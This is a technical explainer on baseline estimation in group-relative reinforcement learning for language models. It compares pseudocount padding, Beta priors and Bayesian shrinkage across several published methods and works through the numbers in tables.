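# Pseudocount priors and shrinkage in group-relative advantage estimation for language model reinforcement learning

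## How group-relative training scores a response

In reinforcement learning, a language model repeatedly answers prompts, a grader scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and code, the grader is usually a program that checks the final answer or runs tests, then returns a reward of 1 or 0. Group-relative methods, of which Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the best known, sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each one with the rest. The comparison is noisy because the group is small, often eight or sixteen answers, and it gives no training signal when every answer earns the same reward. Some researchers have tried to fix these problems by adding imaginary rewards to the group, or by pulling the group's average reward towards an average over many prompts, which statisticians call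 shrinkage.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

A policy is the model's probability distribution over responses, written π(y | x) for response y to prompt x, and a rollout is one complete response sampled from it. Training tries to raise the expected reward J. The gradient of J is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, but nobody can compute it exactly, because that would mean grading every possible response. The policy gradient formula, which goes back to Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992, turns it into something one can estimate from samples:

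∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The last factor, called the score, is the direction that makes response y more probable. To apply the formula, we sample many responses, multiply each one's score by its reward, and average the results. The formula treats the whole response as a single action. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) defend that choice for language models in *Back to Basics*, arguing that the reward arrives only once the response is complete.

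Suppose a grader gave a reward of 101 for a right answer and 100 for a wrong one. The expected gradient would be the same as with rewards of 1 and 0, but each estimate would push the model strongly towards whatever it had sampled, and these pushes would cancel only when averaged over very many samples. To reduce this noise, training subtracts a baseline b from each reward r. The difference r − b is the advantage. Its sign determines whether training reinforces or suppresses a rollout, and its size determines how strongly.

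Subtracting b does not change the expected gradient if b does not depend on the sampled response. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove this in one line in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The subtracted term is b times the average of ∇ log π, which is Σ π ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0 because probabilities sum to one. If b varies with the response, it cannot be factored out of the average, and the proof fails.

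A model with one adjustable number shows how a baseline reduces noise. That number sets the success rate p, the probability of earning reward 1, through a logistic curve. The score is 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one, and the true gradient is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at p = 0.5. Without a baseline, a single rollout gives an estimate of 0.5 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a baseline of 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 if it is right and −0.5 × −0.5 if it is wrong. Both equal the true gradient of 0.25, so the baseline removes all the noise in this example.

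That is a favourable case. At p = 0.9 a baseline of 0.9 gives the same model an estimate of 0.01 nine times in ten and 0.81 the tenth time, a variance of 0.058, where no baseline at all would give 0.0009. The baseline that really minimises variance weights each reward by the squared length of the response's score, and here those lengths are very unequal (0.1 for a right answer, 0.9 for a wrong one). For a language model the lengths are expensive to compute. As Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, explain, the usual practice ignores them and looks for the baseline that lies closest to the rewards:

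E[(r − b)²] = Var(r) + (b − p)²

By this criterion, the best baseline is p, and the penalty for any other baseline is the square of its difference from p. Since p is unknown, every method has to estimate it.

How much variance matters is open to dispute. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B models on human-preference data with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm before GRPO, and varied the setting that trades variance against bias. Reward fell steadily as they accepted more bias to reduce variance. They suggest that the gradient estimates already have fairly low variance because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few continuations. Their rewards came from a learned reward model and their bias from a learned value estimate, so the result does not carry over directly to 0/1 checkers and group averages, but it is a reason for caution about any fix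 that reduces variance by adding bias.

### From a group of rollouts to an advantage

PPO estimates its baseline with a critic, a second neural network that is usually about as large as the model under training, according to Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the critic. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and uses their own average:

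A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of rollout i receives the same advantage, A_i. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping, which removes any further gain in the objective from moving a token's probability more than a set fraction, typically about 20%, above or below its value at sampling time.

Two close relatives leave out the division. The plain centred advantage is r_i minus the group mean; *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed it under the name Dr. GRPO, because the division gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to preference training, compares each rollout with the average of the others:

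A_i = r_i − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)

The proof above applies to the leave-one-out baseline because that baseline contains nothing from rollout i. The proof does not cover the group mean, which includes r_i, but the effect is small. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the centred advantage is exactly (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage. In a group of eight, the centred version therefore gives seven eighths of the unbiased gradient, in the same direction, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up the difference.

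In a group of eight rollouts with one correct, the mean reward is 0.125, so the success has a centred advantage of +0.875 and each of the seven failures has −0.125. Centred advantages always sum to zero. Dividing them by the standard deviation, √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331, gives +2.65 and −0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a shortcut for the success's advantage, √(failures/successes), which here is √7, or 2.65. These figures use the population standard deviation. Code that uses the sample version, which has seven in the denominator instead of eight, gives +2.47 and −0.35. The table compares this group with others of the same size.

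| Right answers out of 8 | Centred (right / wrong) | Leave-one-out (right / wrong) | Divided by standard deviation (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +1 / −0.143 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +0.571 / −0.571 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.143 / −1 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none | 0 / none |

Bay and Yearick also show that, with 0/1 rewards, a group's update always points from the average score of the wrong rollouts towards the average score of the right ones. Its size is the group's standard deviation σ under GRPO, which divides by σ, and σ² under the centred version, which does not. For the group with one success, the size is 0.33 under GRPO and 0.11 under the centred version, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 for an even split.

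Published recipes now tend to subtract the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation, though much research still takes the original formula as its reference. The largest test comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare design choices. They tried dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the standard deviation over the whole batch, and not dividing, and found similar performance. They adopted the batch-wide version because it was marginally better. Zeng and colleagues use leave-one-out centring without division, and *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the plain centred advantage.

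Groups have stayed small because models generate rollouts one token at a time, which took up most of each training step in Verma's runs. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, but Zeng and colleagues put the usual number at 16 or fewer even in industrial training, and their main experiments on mathematics used four. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) holds G at 8 in its main sweep and enlarges the batch by adding prompts. There is also little evidence that larger groups help enough to justify the extra generation. Khatri and colleagues tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per prompt, cutting the number of prompts to hold the total fixed, and their performance curves hardly changed. They leave open whether differences would appear in batches of 2,000 or more.

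A small group gives a rough baseline. The group mean differs from the true success rate p by about √(p(1 − p)/G), where G is the number of rollouts. At p = 0.5, this error is 0.25 for four rollouts and 0.125 for sixteen, so halving the error requires four times as many rollouts.

### Unanimous groups

The top and bottom rows of the table show the second weakness. When all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so each advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient. With the division, the formula becomes 0/0, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard implementations in setting the advantage to zero. Other code adds a small constant to the divisor, which also gives exactly zero, as *BV-Blend* (2026) proves.

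A prompt with success rate p produces a unanimous group with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is 66% at p = 0.05 and G = 8. Every response in a unanimous group gets zero advantage. These zeros add no bias to the centred estimate beyond the factor of seven eighths, because the advantages in the prompt's mixed groups are large enough to offset them on average. But the entire signal for a hard prompt comes from a minority of its groups, and the responses generated for the other groups contribute nothing to it.

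In training runs, a large share of groups are unanimous, meaning that their responses are all right or all wrong. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with groups of 16 and found that nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early on and about 35% still were at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of prompts had no correct rollout in runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Both figures leave out groups that were entirely right, so the total share of unanimous groups was higher. Entirely wrong groups are more common on hard problems. On the difficult problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% at least once in 16 attempts. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter run on competition mathematics in which 70% of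 steps showed zero reward. He had decided to stop the run before he saw that the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

Bay and Yearick offer a broader estimate, though it comes from a fixed model rather than from training. They took 215,608 problems from the Big-Math collection, each with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts, and computed the share that would give a unanimous group. That share was 59% at G = 4, 44% at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. The mix also shifts as a model learns, because prompts it has mastered start to yield all-correct groups. In their simulated run on 6,000 prompts, each with one adjustable parameter, the unanimous share rose towards 100%.

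Many teams discard these groups. Khatri and colleagues reached a higher performance ceiling when they excluded such groups from the batch over which the loss is averaged, and *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) describes the same filter. But discarding them doesn't recover the compute already used to generate the responses, which is part of the appeal of a method that can extract a signal from them.

### Pseudo-observations and cautious actions

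A pseudo-observation is an imaginary reward that is included in the group's statistics but belongs to no response. With no response to make more or less likely, it has no gradient of its own and acts only through the baseline. Zhang and colleagues in effect add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a group whose responses all succeed or all fail. The pseudocount κ, the number of imaginary rewards, is therefore 2, and the prior mean m, their average, is 0.5. Eight failures then have a mean of 1/10 instead of 0, so each real failure gets an advantage of −0.1 before any division. Eight successes have a mean of 9/10 instead of 1, so each gets +0.1.

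Every rollout in a failed group receives that small negative number, whatever the rollout did. This matters for cautious actions, which are responses that abstain, ask, defer or decline instead of attempting the task. If a user writes "Book me a flight to Portland on Friday", asking whether they mean Portland, Oregon or Portland, Maine is a cautious action, while picking one and booking the flight is an attempt.

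People describe such actions as "rarely rewarded", which can mean two different things. Suppose first that the model asks in only 2% of its rollouts, that asking always earns reward 1, and that attempts succeed 30% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.314, so asking earns 0.686 more than the average response. But 85% of groups of eight contain no rollout that asks, so training rarely samples it.

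Suppose the model asks a question in 40% of its rollouts, but usually about an irrelevant detail such as seat preference, so the grader credits only one question in twenty. Attempts again succeed 30% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.20, and asking scores 0.15 below that average. Fewer than 2% of groups contain no rollout that asks, so a larger group would only confirm the low score.

In both situations, exactly 2% of all rollouts are cautious and rewarded, so a log that counts only those rollouts can't be used to distinguish the two. In the first, asking earns reward, but the model asks too rarely for training to reinforce it. In the second, most of the model's questions are bad, so a correct gradient under this grader makes it ask less often.

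## Deciding whether a padded estimator is Bayesian shrinkage

Padding a group with imaginary rewards can exactly reproduce a Bayesian estimate of the prompt's success rate. Some published methods meet the conditions for this and others do not, although both kinds give nearly identical numbers when every rollout in a group fails.

### The padding identity

Take a group of G rollouts with s successes, and add κ pseudo-observations whose average is m. The padded group has G + κ rewards that sum to s + κm, so its mean is

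b = (s + κm) / (G + κ) = (1 − w) · (s/G) + w · m, where w = κ/(G + κ)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the group mean s/G and the prior mean m, so padding a group is the same as pulling its mean towards m. With two successes in eight rollouts and two pseudo-observations that average 0.5, counting gives (2 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.3, and the weighted average gives 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The pseudocount κ need not be a whole number.

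Bayesian statistics reaches the same formula by another route. It starts from a prior, which is a distribution over the values that p might take before anyone samples the group. The usual choice for an unknown probability is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1−p)^(β−1). The probability of a particular run of s successes and G − s failures is p^s · (1−p)^(G−s). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives p^(α+s−1) · (1−p)^(β+G−s−1). This is again a Beta distribution, with s added to α and G − s added to β, and statisticians call it the posterior. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so the posterior mean is

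(α + s) / (α + β + G)

Setting α = κm and β = κ(1 − m) turns this into the padded baseline, where α is the number of imaginary successes and β the number of imaginary failures.

The posterior mean is useful because the penalty for a baseline is its squared distance from p. If success rates across prompts follow the prior, no other function of the group's rewards has a smaller average squared distance. The average squared error is E[p(1 − p)]/G for the group mean and E[p(1 − p)]/(G + κ) for the posterior mean, so shrinkage removes a share w of the error. If all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally common, the error with eight rollouts is 1/48 for the group mean and 1/60 for the posterior mean, which is 20% less.

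### Graded rewards and the meaning of κ

Many graders give partial credit, and then the Beta distribution no longer fits. The standard substitute is a normal model, in which each prompt has a true mean reward. Across prompts, that mean varies around m with variance τ². On any one prompt, individual rewards vary around the prompt's mean with variance σ². Bayes' rule weights each piece of information by the inverse of its variance, which is σ²/G for the average of G rewards and τ² for the prior:

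posterior mean = (G/σ² · group mean + 1/τ² · m) / (G/σ² + 1/τ²)

Multiplying top and bottom by σ² gives (G · group mean + κm)/(G + κ), with

κ = σ²/τ² = within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance

If rewards on one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the prompts' means have a standard deviation of 0.15, then κ is 0.09/0.0225, or 4, and the prior gets a third of the weight in the baseline for a group of eight. If the prompts' means vary more, κ falls and the group mean gets more weight.

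The same ratio holds for 0/1 rewards. Under a Beta prior, the average of p(1 − p) divided by the variance of p is exactly α + β. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), for example, fits a Beta(0.32, 0.30) distribution to Qwen3-4B's solve rates on a set of prompts. The within-prompt variance is about 0.096 and the between-prompt variance about 0.153, so κ is about 0.63. On those prompts, the prior should contribute only 7% of the baseline for a group of eight.

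### What four priors do to a group of eight

The flat prior, Beta(1,1), treats every success rate as equally likely and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½,½), another common default, adds half of each and puts more weight near 0 and 1. The other two priors in the table each add a single imaginary reward. All the advantages are centred on the padded baseline.

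| Prior | κ | m | 0 of 8 right | 1 of 8 right (right / wrong) | 8 of 8 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 0 |
| Beta(1,1) | 2 | 0.5 | −0.100 | +0.800 / −0.200 | +0.100 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½,½) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.056 | +0.833 / −0.167 | +0.056 |
| One pseudo-success | 1 | 1 | −0.111 | +0.778 / −0.222 | 0 |
| One pseudo-failure | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.889 / −0.111 | +0.111 |

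*Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026), which puts a Jeffreys prior on each prompt, calculates a baseline of 1/18 after eight failures and 1/34 after sixteen. The penalty on each failed rollout therefore shrinks as the group grows.

Every prior in the table also changes the mixed group. Under Beta(1,1), the advantage of a lone success falls from +0.875 to +0.8, and that of each of the seven failures falls from −0.125 to −0.2. The eight advantages no longer sum to zero. Their sum is Gw times the group mean minus m, or Gw(group mean − m), which equals −0.6 here and −0.8 when all eight rollouts fail. Taking the baseline from a prior necessarily changes mixed groups in this way, but several methods leave these changes out.

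### Three questions to ask of a method

Three questions separate Bayesian shrinkage from rules that only resemble it:

1. Does some prior yield this baseline for every possible group?
2. Does the method apply the same rule to all groups?
3. Does the method fix its prior without looking at this group?

One way to check for a prior is to compute the baseline for each s from 0 to G. Under a Beta prior, the baseline rises in equal steps of 1/(G + κ), so unequal steps rule out every Beta prior. Other priors can produce unequal steps, so ruling them out takes more work.

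It matters whether a method applies the same rule to every group because a prior describes a prompt before the group is sampled. If a method applies its prior only after eight failures, the observed rewards determine whether there is a prior at all.

The last question is meant to prevent counting the same evidence twice. If the prior mean depends on this group's rewards, those rewards enter the baseline both as data and through the prior. A prior may still come from data about other prompts. *EBPO* (2026), for instance, uses a baseline of the form (1 − S) times the group mean plus S times a global success rate, which is the padding identity with S in place of w.

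### A virtual success in every group

*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds one virtual reward, equal to the maximum possible, to each group's statistics. With 0/1 rewards the baseline is (s + 1)/(G + 1), so κ and m are both 1, as in the pseudo-success row of the table. The matching prior has α = 1 and β = 0.

Beta(1,0) is an improper prior. Its density is proportional to 1/(1 − p), which grows so fast near p = 1 that its integral is infinite, so it cannot be normalized. The posterior is proper if the group contains at least one failure. If all eight rollouts succeed, the posterior is improper too, but the formula still gives a baseline of 1, so every advantage is zero. Nan and colleagues filter out those groups anyway.

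The method therefore counts as shrinkage, although its prior, Beta(1,0), is an improper limiting case. A proper prior such as Beta(1, 0.001) would give almost the same baseline in every group. Impropriety is not a serious objection in itself, because the plain group mean also corresponds to an improper prior, Beta(0,0), which has no pseudo-observations. The more notable feature of Beta(1,0) is its mean of 1, which amounts to expecting success on every prompt before seeing any rollouts.

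The virtual reward moves the baseline by w(m − group mean), so it raises the baseline most when few rollouts succeed. At G = 8 the baseline rises by 0.111 if no rollout succeeds and by only 0.014 if seven do. Nan and colleagues describe this baseline as "always above the observed rewards", which is true only of a group with no successes. With one success in eight, the baseline is 0.222, which is above the reward for the seven failures but well below the reward for the success.

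Nan and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the padded group, a step the identity does not cover. In a group of eight responses with one success, the success then has an advantage of 1.76 and each failure has −0.50, compared with 2.47 and −0.35 without padding. Nan and colleagues tighten the clipping on responses with negative advantages because the advantages sum to less than zero in any group with a failure. Training can lower a token's probability by 16% before clipping takes effect, but can raise it by 24%.

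### Padding only the unanimous groups

Zhang and colleagues derive the padding in their method, AERO, as the posterior mean under a Beta(1,1) prior. But they apply it only to unanimous groups and use the group's own average for mixed ones.

For a group of eight, this gives baselines of 0.1, 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 0.875, and then 0.9. The first and last steps are 0.025 and all the others are 0.125, so no Beta prior fits.

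No prior of any other shape fits either. Let x = p/(1 − p) be the odds of success, and take the averages of 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ under the supposed prior, with each value of p weighted by (1 − p)⁹. If b is the posterior mean after s successes in eight, Bayes' rule makes the average of x^(s+1) equal to b/(1 − b) times the average of x^s. Baselines of 0.1, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375 at zero, one, two and three successes then force the five averages into the proportions 945 : 105 : 15 : 5 : 3. Now consider the square

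(x² − x + 0.1)² = x⁴ − 2x³ + 1.2x² − 0.2x + 0.01

In the same units, the square's average would be 3 − 10 + 18 − 21 + 9.45 = −0.55. A square cannot have a negative average, so the prior does not exist.

This argument depends on the value 0.1 and might not apply to a rule that makes a smaller adjustment. For example, a prior does exist for a rule that uses 0.05 after eight failures, 0.95 after eight successes and the group mean otherwise. That prior treats about 9% of prompts as impossible and 9% as certain to succeed, and gives all the rest success rates of almost exactly 7%, 33%, 67% or 93%. Nobody would believe this about a set of prompts, and a larger group would require a different prior. So even when some prior fits a method, it is still worth checking whether the method treats all groups alike.

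The complete AERO procedure departs further from a posterior mean. When all eight initial rollouts fail, Zhang and colleagues sample two more at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out. If fewer than half the rollouts in a group are right, they keep one wrong rollout for each right one and, in their analysis, take the mean over the rollouts that remain. A prompt with one success in ten attempts then has a baseline of 0.5, while a prompt with no success in eight has a baseline of 0.1. The Beta(1,1) posterior means would be 0.17 and 0.1.

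*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on a model for operations research, describes a simpler rule called Virtual Reward. The baseline is a constant 0.1 if a group contains no correct response, and the group mean otherwise. When all eight responses in a group fail with a reward of 0, each advantage is −0.1, the same as under a Beta(1,1) prior.

The agreement is a coincidence of group size, because the Beta(1,1) baseline after G failures is 1/(G + 2), which equals 0.1 only when G is 8. It would be 0.167 with four responses and 0.056 with sixteen, while the constant stays at 0.1. The argument about squares also applies here, because it uses only the baselines from zero to three successes. In the identity, the rule sets w to 1 in groups where every response fails and to 0 in all others, so no fixed pseudocount describes it.

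The difference grows when failures are graded by severity. The Shenzhen grader gives a failed response 0, −0.1 or −0.15 depending on how badly it fails, so the constant baseline yields advantages of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.25. Suppose all eight responses earn −0.15. A shrinkage baseline falls with the group's rewards, so two pseudo-observations averaging 0.5 would put it at −0.02 and each advantage at −0.13, about half of the −0.25 that the constant gives.

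*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also adds virtual rewards only to unanimous groups, with values that depend on the outcome. It adds them only when the share of unanimous groups in the batch exceeds a moving threshold, which starts at one half. Each unanimous group then receives G times the square root of that share, rounded up. For example, if nine groups in sixteen are unanimous, a unanimous group of eight receives six virtual rewards. These are evenly spaced from 6/7 down to 1/7 if all the real rollouts succeeded, and from 0.1 down to 0.017 if all failed.

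The prior mean is thus 0.5 after eight successes and 0.058 after eight failures, with the same pseudocount of 6. The centred advantages are +0.214 and −0.025. A single prior has one mean, fixed before the rewards are observed, but here the mean depends on the rewards. The pseudocount also depends slightly on the group, because it is determined by the share of unanimous groups in a batch that includes this one. He and colleagues use the virtual rewards to give the group some spread, so that dividing by the standard deviation produces a usable advantage. They do not present these rewards as an estimate of the success rate.

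Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding*, simplify this idea to a single virtual reward of 0, which they call a virtual negative anchor. They train a video model on multiple-choice questions without knowing the right answers, so they reward each response by how strongly the others agree with it. If all three responses to a question choose the same option, each earns 1. The anchor lowers the mean to 0.75, so each response's advantage is +0.25 before division.

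A Beta(0,1) prior, which adds a single pseudo-failure, gives the same +0.25, but the estimator still can't be read as Bayesian, for two reasons. Mixed groups receive no anchor, and the rewards are not independent attempts with a common success rate. In one example, two responses choose option A and one chooses D, and the rewards are 0.68 for each A and 0.32 for the D. If one of the A responses had chosen D instead, the remaining A would have received a different reward, so a response has no fixed chance of success that a posterior could describe.

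### What the posterior describes

*CoRPO* (2025) treats the group mean as an estimator of the policy's true expected reward on the prompt. With 0/1 rewards, that expected reward is p, and a padded baseline is another estimator of it. The posterior is a distribution over p for one prompt and the policy at the current training step.

In the flight-booking example, suppose two groups of eight rollouts each contain two successes. In the first group, the two successes asked which Portland the user meant, and the other six rollouts booked flights to the wrong city. In the second, the two successes booked the right flight, and the other six rollouts failed after asking about seat preference. Under Beta(1,1), both groups have the same posterior and the same baseline of 0.3. Because only the number of successes enters the posterior, it contains no separate estimates of how well asking and booking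 work.

If all eight rollouts book a flight and fail, the posterior mean is 0.1. This estimates the model's overall success rate on this prompt, given its current mixture of asking and booking. The rollouts give no evidence about whether asking would have succeeded, since none of them asked.

The method also does not maintain a distribution over the model's parameters. Once it has computed the baseline, it applies the usual policy-gradient update, which changes p. If training returns to the prompt with the same fixed prior, the new estimate does not use the earlier rewards. "Bayesian" therefore describes only the baseline. When the prior is right, the baseline is guaranteed a small average error in estimating p, but the gradient can still be biased because the padded mean includes the reward of the rollout being evaluated.

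### Adding a real answer instead

Some methods put an actual response into a unanimous group, which looks like padding in the reward statistics but trains the model differently. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* describes both the constant baseline and a variant called Replay, which stores one verified correct response for each prompt. If a group contains no success, Replay finds the most common type of failure and replaces the longest response of that type with the stored success.

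With seven failures at 0 and one stored success at 1, the advantages are the same as in an ordinary group with one success, so the update makes the stored solution more likely. Under the constant baseline, all eight failures get an advantage of −0.1. The update makes them less likely, but with no successful example, it doesn't direct the probability they lose toward any particular response.

A pseudo-success cannot supply that missing direction, because it has no text to reinforce. Replay can supply it by adding a stored response to the group, but the current model did not sample that response, and Replay does not correct for this. The group is therefore no longer a fair sample of the current model's responses.

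In *EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model watches a clip and chooses which of two descriptions better captures a person's emotion. If all four sampled outputs are wrong, the method adds the correct label to the group. The label gets an advantage of +u and each wrong output gets −u, where u is one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.3, the advantages are +0.7 and −0.7. A single pseudo-success in a group of four would instead give each wrong output −0.2 and reinforce nothing. The added label works much like a supervised training example, and the calculation does not use an estimate of the success rate.

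The same contrast exists for groups in which every attempt succeeds. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained only on problems that the starting model had solved in eight attempts out of eight. In one experiment, they appended two or three imaginary zeros to the rewards. Two zeros lower the mean of eight successes to 0.8 and give each success +0.2 before division, which they say strengthens the signal "without introducing new information". As a prior, the zeros would imply an expected success rate of 0, although the problems were chosen because the model had solved them every time.

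In another experiment, they instructed the model to write incorrect solutions and replaced two ordinary rollouts with two of these. With six successes and two failures, the mean reward is 0.75, so before division each success gets an advantage of +0.25 and each incorrect solution gets −0.75. The failures now have text, so training lowers the probability of the mistakes in them.

Another option is to leave the group unchanged and score its members more finely. In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) train robot policies and add 0.2 times a quality score between 0 and 1 to each 0/1 reward. By default, the score reflects the largest force the robot applied to any object other than its target. Two failed attempts with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 then earn 0.18 and 0.06, while any success earns at least 1. A leave-one-out baseline turns those differences into advantages that sum to zero, so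 training reinforces the gentler failure and suppresses the rougher one. Padding would give both failures the same negative advantage.

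## Choosing the value and number of the pseudo-observations

A method that applies one prior to every group counts as Bayesian shrinkage, but it can still estimate success rates badly. Its accuracy depends on how far the prior mean m is from a prompt's true success rate p and on how many pseudo-observations pull the baseline towards m. The simplest methods fix m and the number of pseudo-observations before training and use the same values for every prompt. Others give each prompt its own prior, based on its past results or on a model that predicts its results.

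### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest fixed prior is the uniform one, Beta(1,1). Its baseline, (s + 1)/(G + 2), is the rule of succession. Laplace set out the underlying method in a 1774 memoir. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes it as the first widely read account of inverse probability, which means inferring unknown chances from observed outcomes.

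Laplace (1814), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, begins with an urn that holds two balls, each either black or white. Someone draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws white again. The chance of drawing white twice is 1 if both balls are white and 1/4 if only one is. These two hypotheses therefore have probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5, and the chance that a third draw is white is 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

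When the chance of an event is unknown, Laplace lets it take any value from zero to one, so the sum over two hypotheses becomes an integral. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, writes out the general case, which for s successes in G rollouts is

∫ p^(s+1) (1−p)^(G−s) dp / ∫ p^s (1−p)^(G−s) dp = (s + 1)/(G + 2)

The integrand in the denominator weights each value of p by how probable it makes the observed results. The integrand in the numerator multiplies that weight by p, the probability of another success.

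Laplace used the rule to calculate the odds that the sun would rise the next day. Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he got 1,826,214 to one. The rule is meant for someone who knows only the count, and Laplace explained in his next sentence that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes days and seasons. Later writers who mocked the figure often left that sentence out.

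The main objection is to the uniform prior, which Zabell calls the rule's "Achilles's heel". It sets the chance of success at one half for any event before the first trial. John Maynard Keynes asked whether a person who knows no Arabic should give even odds to every statement in Arabic. Critics also pointed out that anyone who understands the description of an event already knows something about it.

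Whether a prior is uniform also depends on the scale. A prior could just as reasonably be uniform over the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the parameter of a one-parameter model that sets p through a logistic curve. A uniform density over the log-odds is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)) as a density over p. This is Beta(0,0), the improper prior with no pseudo-observations. After eight failures and no successes, the baseline is 0.1 under the prior uniform in p and 0 under the prior uniform in the log-odds.

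For language models, the predictions of a uniform prior can be checked against training data. The prior makes every number of successes from 0 to G equally likely, so with groups of eight, two of the nine possible counts are unanimous and about 22% of groups should be all successes or all failures. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* reports that 51.4% of groups were unanimous for the untrained Qwen3-1.7B on 37,970 mathematics prompts.

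*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi et al., 2026) uses a uniform prior to decide which prompts should get more rollouts, and describes this prior as reflecting "the absence of prior knowledge". Under that prior, 12.5% of prompts would need at least eight rollouts to produce a first success, but in the paper's measurements with Llama-3.2-3B on the MATH training set, more than 28% needed that many.

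### Jeffreys' prior

Harold Jeffreys looked for a prior that would not depend on the choice of scale. *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (Jeffreys, 1946) bases it on a quantity that stays the same under any change of parameter. In modern terms, the prior density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply one observation distinguishes between neighbouring values of the parameter.

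For a 0/1 reward, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)). The Jeffreys prior is proportional to its square root, p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2), which makes it Beta(½,½) and the baseline (s + ½)/(G + 1). Switching from p to another scale, such as log-odds, multiplies the information by the square of the derivative of p with respect to that scale. The square root is therefore multiplied by the derivative's absolute value, which is how a probability density transforms, so the prior is the same on both scales.

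Jeffreys' prior, which has one pseudo-observation instead of the uniform prior's two, puts 14% of prompts below a success rate of 0.05, compared with 5% under the uniform prior. The 14% is closer to the measurements above, but this is a coincidence, because the derivation of Jeffreys' prior uses no information about prompts.

### When a fixed prior reduces the error

The padded baseline is (s + κm)/(G + κ). On average s equals Gp, so the baseline misses p by κ(m − p)/(G + κ) on average. This is its bias. The variance of s is Gp(1 − p), and dividing s by G + κ divides that variance by (G + κ)². The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

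MSE = [Gp(1 − p) + κ²(m − p)²] / (G + κ)²

The group mean has an error of p(1 − p)/G. Padding reduces the error if

(m − p)² < p(1 − p) · (2/κ + 1/G)

For the rule of succession at G = 8, the right-hand side is 1.125 · p(1 − p), and the condition holds for p between about 0.14 and 0.86. Increasing G changes these limits only slightly, toward 0.146 and 0.854. The table gives the errors (multiplied by 1,000) at several success rates and the range of p in which each prior improves on the group mean.

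| Prior, G = 8 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | Better than the group mean for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (group mean) | 2.5 | 11.3 | 26.3 | 31.3 | – |
| Jeffreys | 4.8 | 10.9 | 21.2 | 24.7 | p from 0.09 to 0.91 |
| Rule of succession | 10.8 | 13.6 | 18.4 | 20.0 | p from 0.14 to 0.86 |
| Minimax (κ = √8, m = ½) | 17.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 | p from 0.16 to 0.84 |
| One pseudo-success | 13.8 | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.8 | p above 0.32 |
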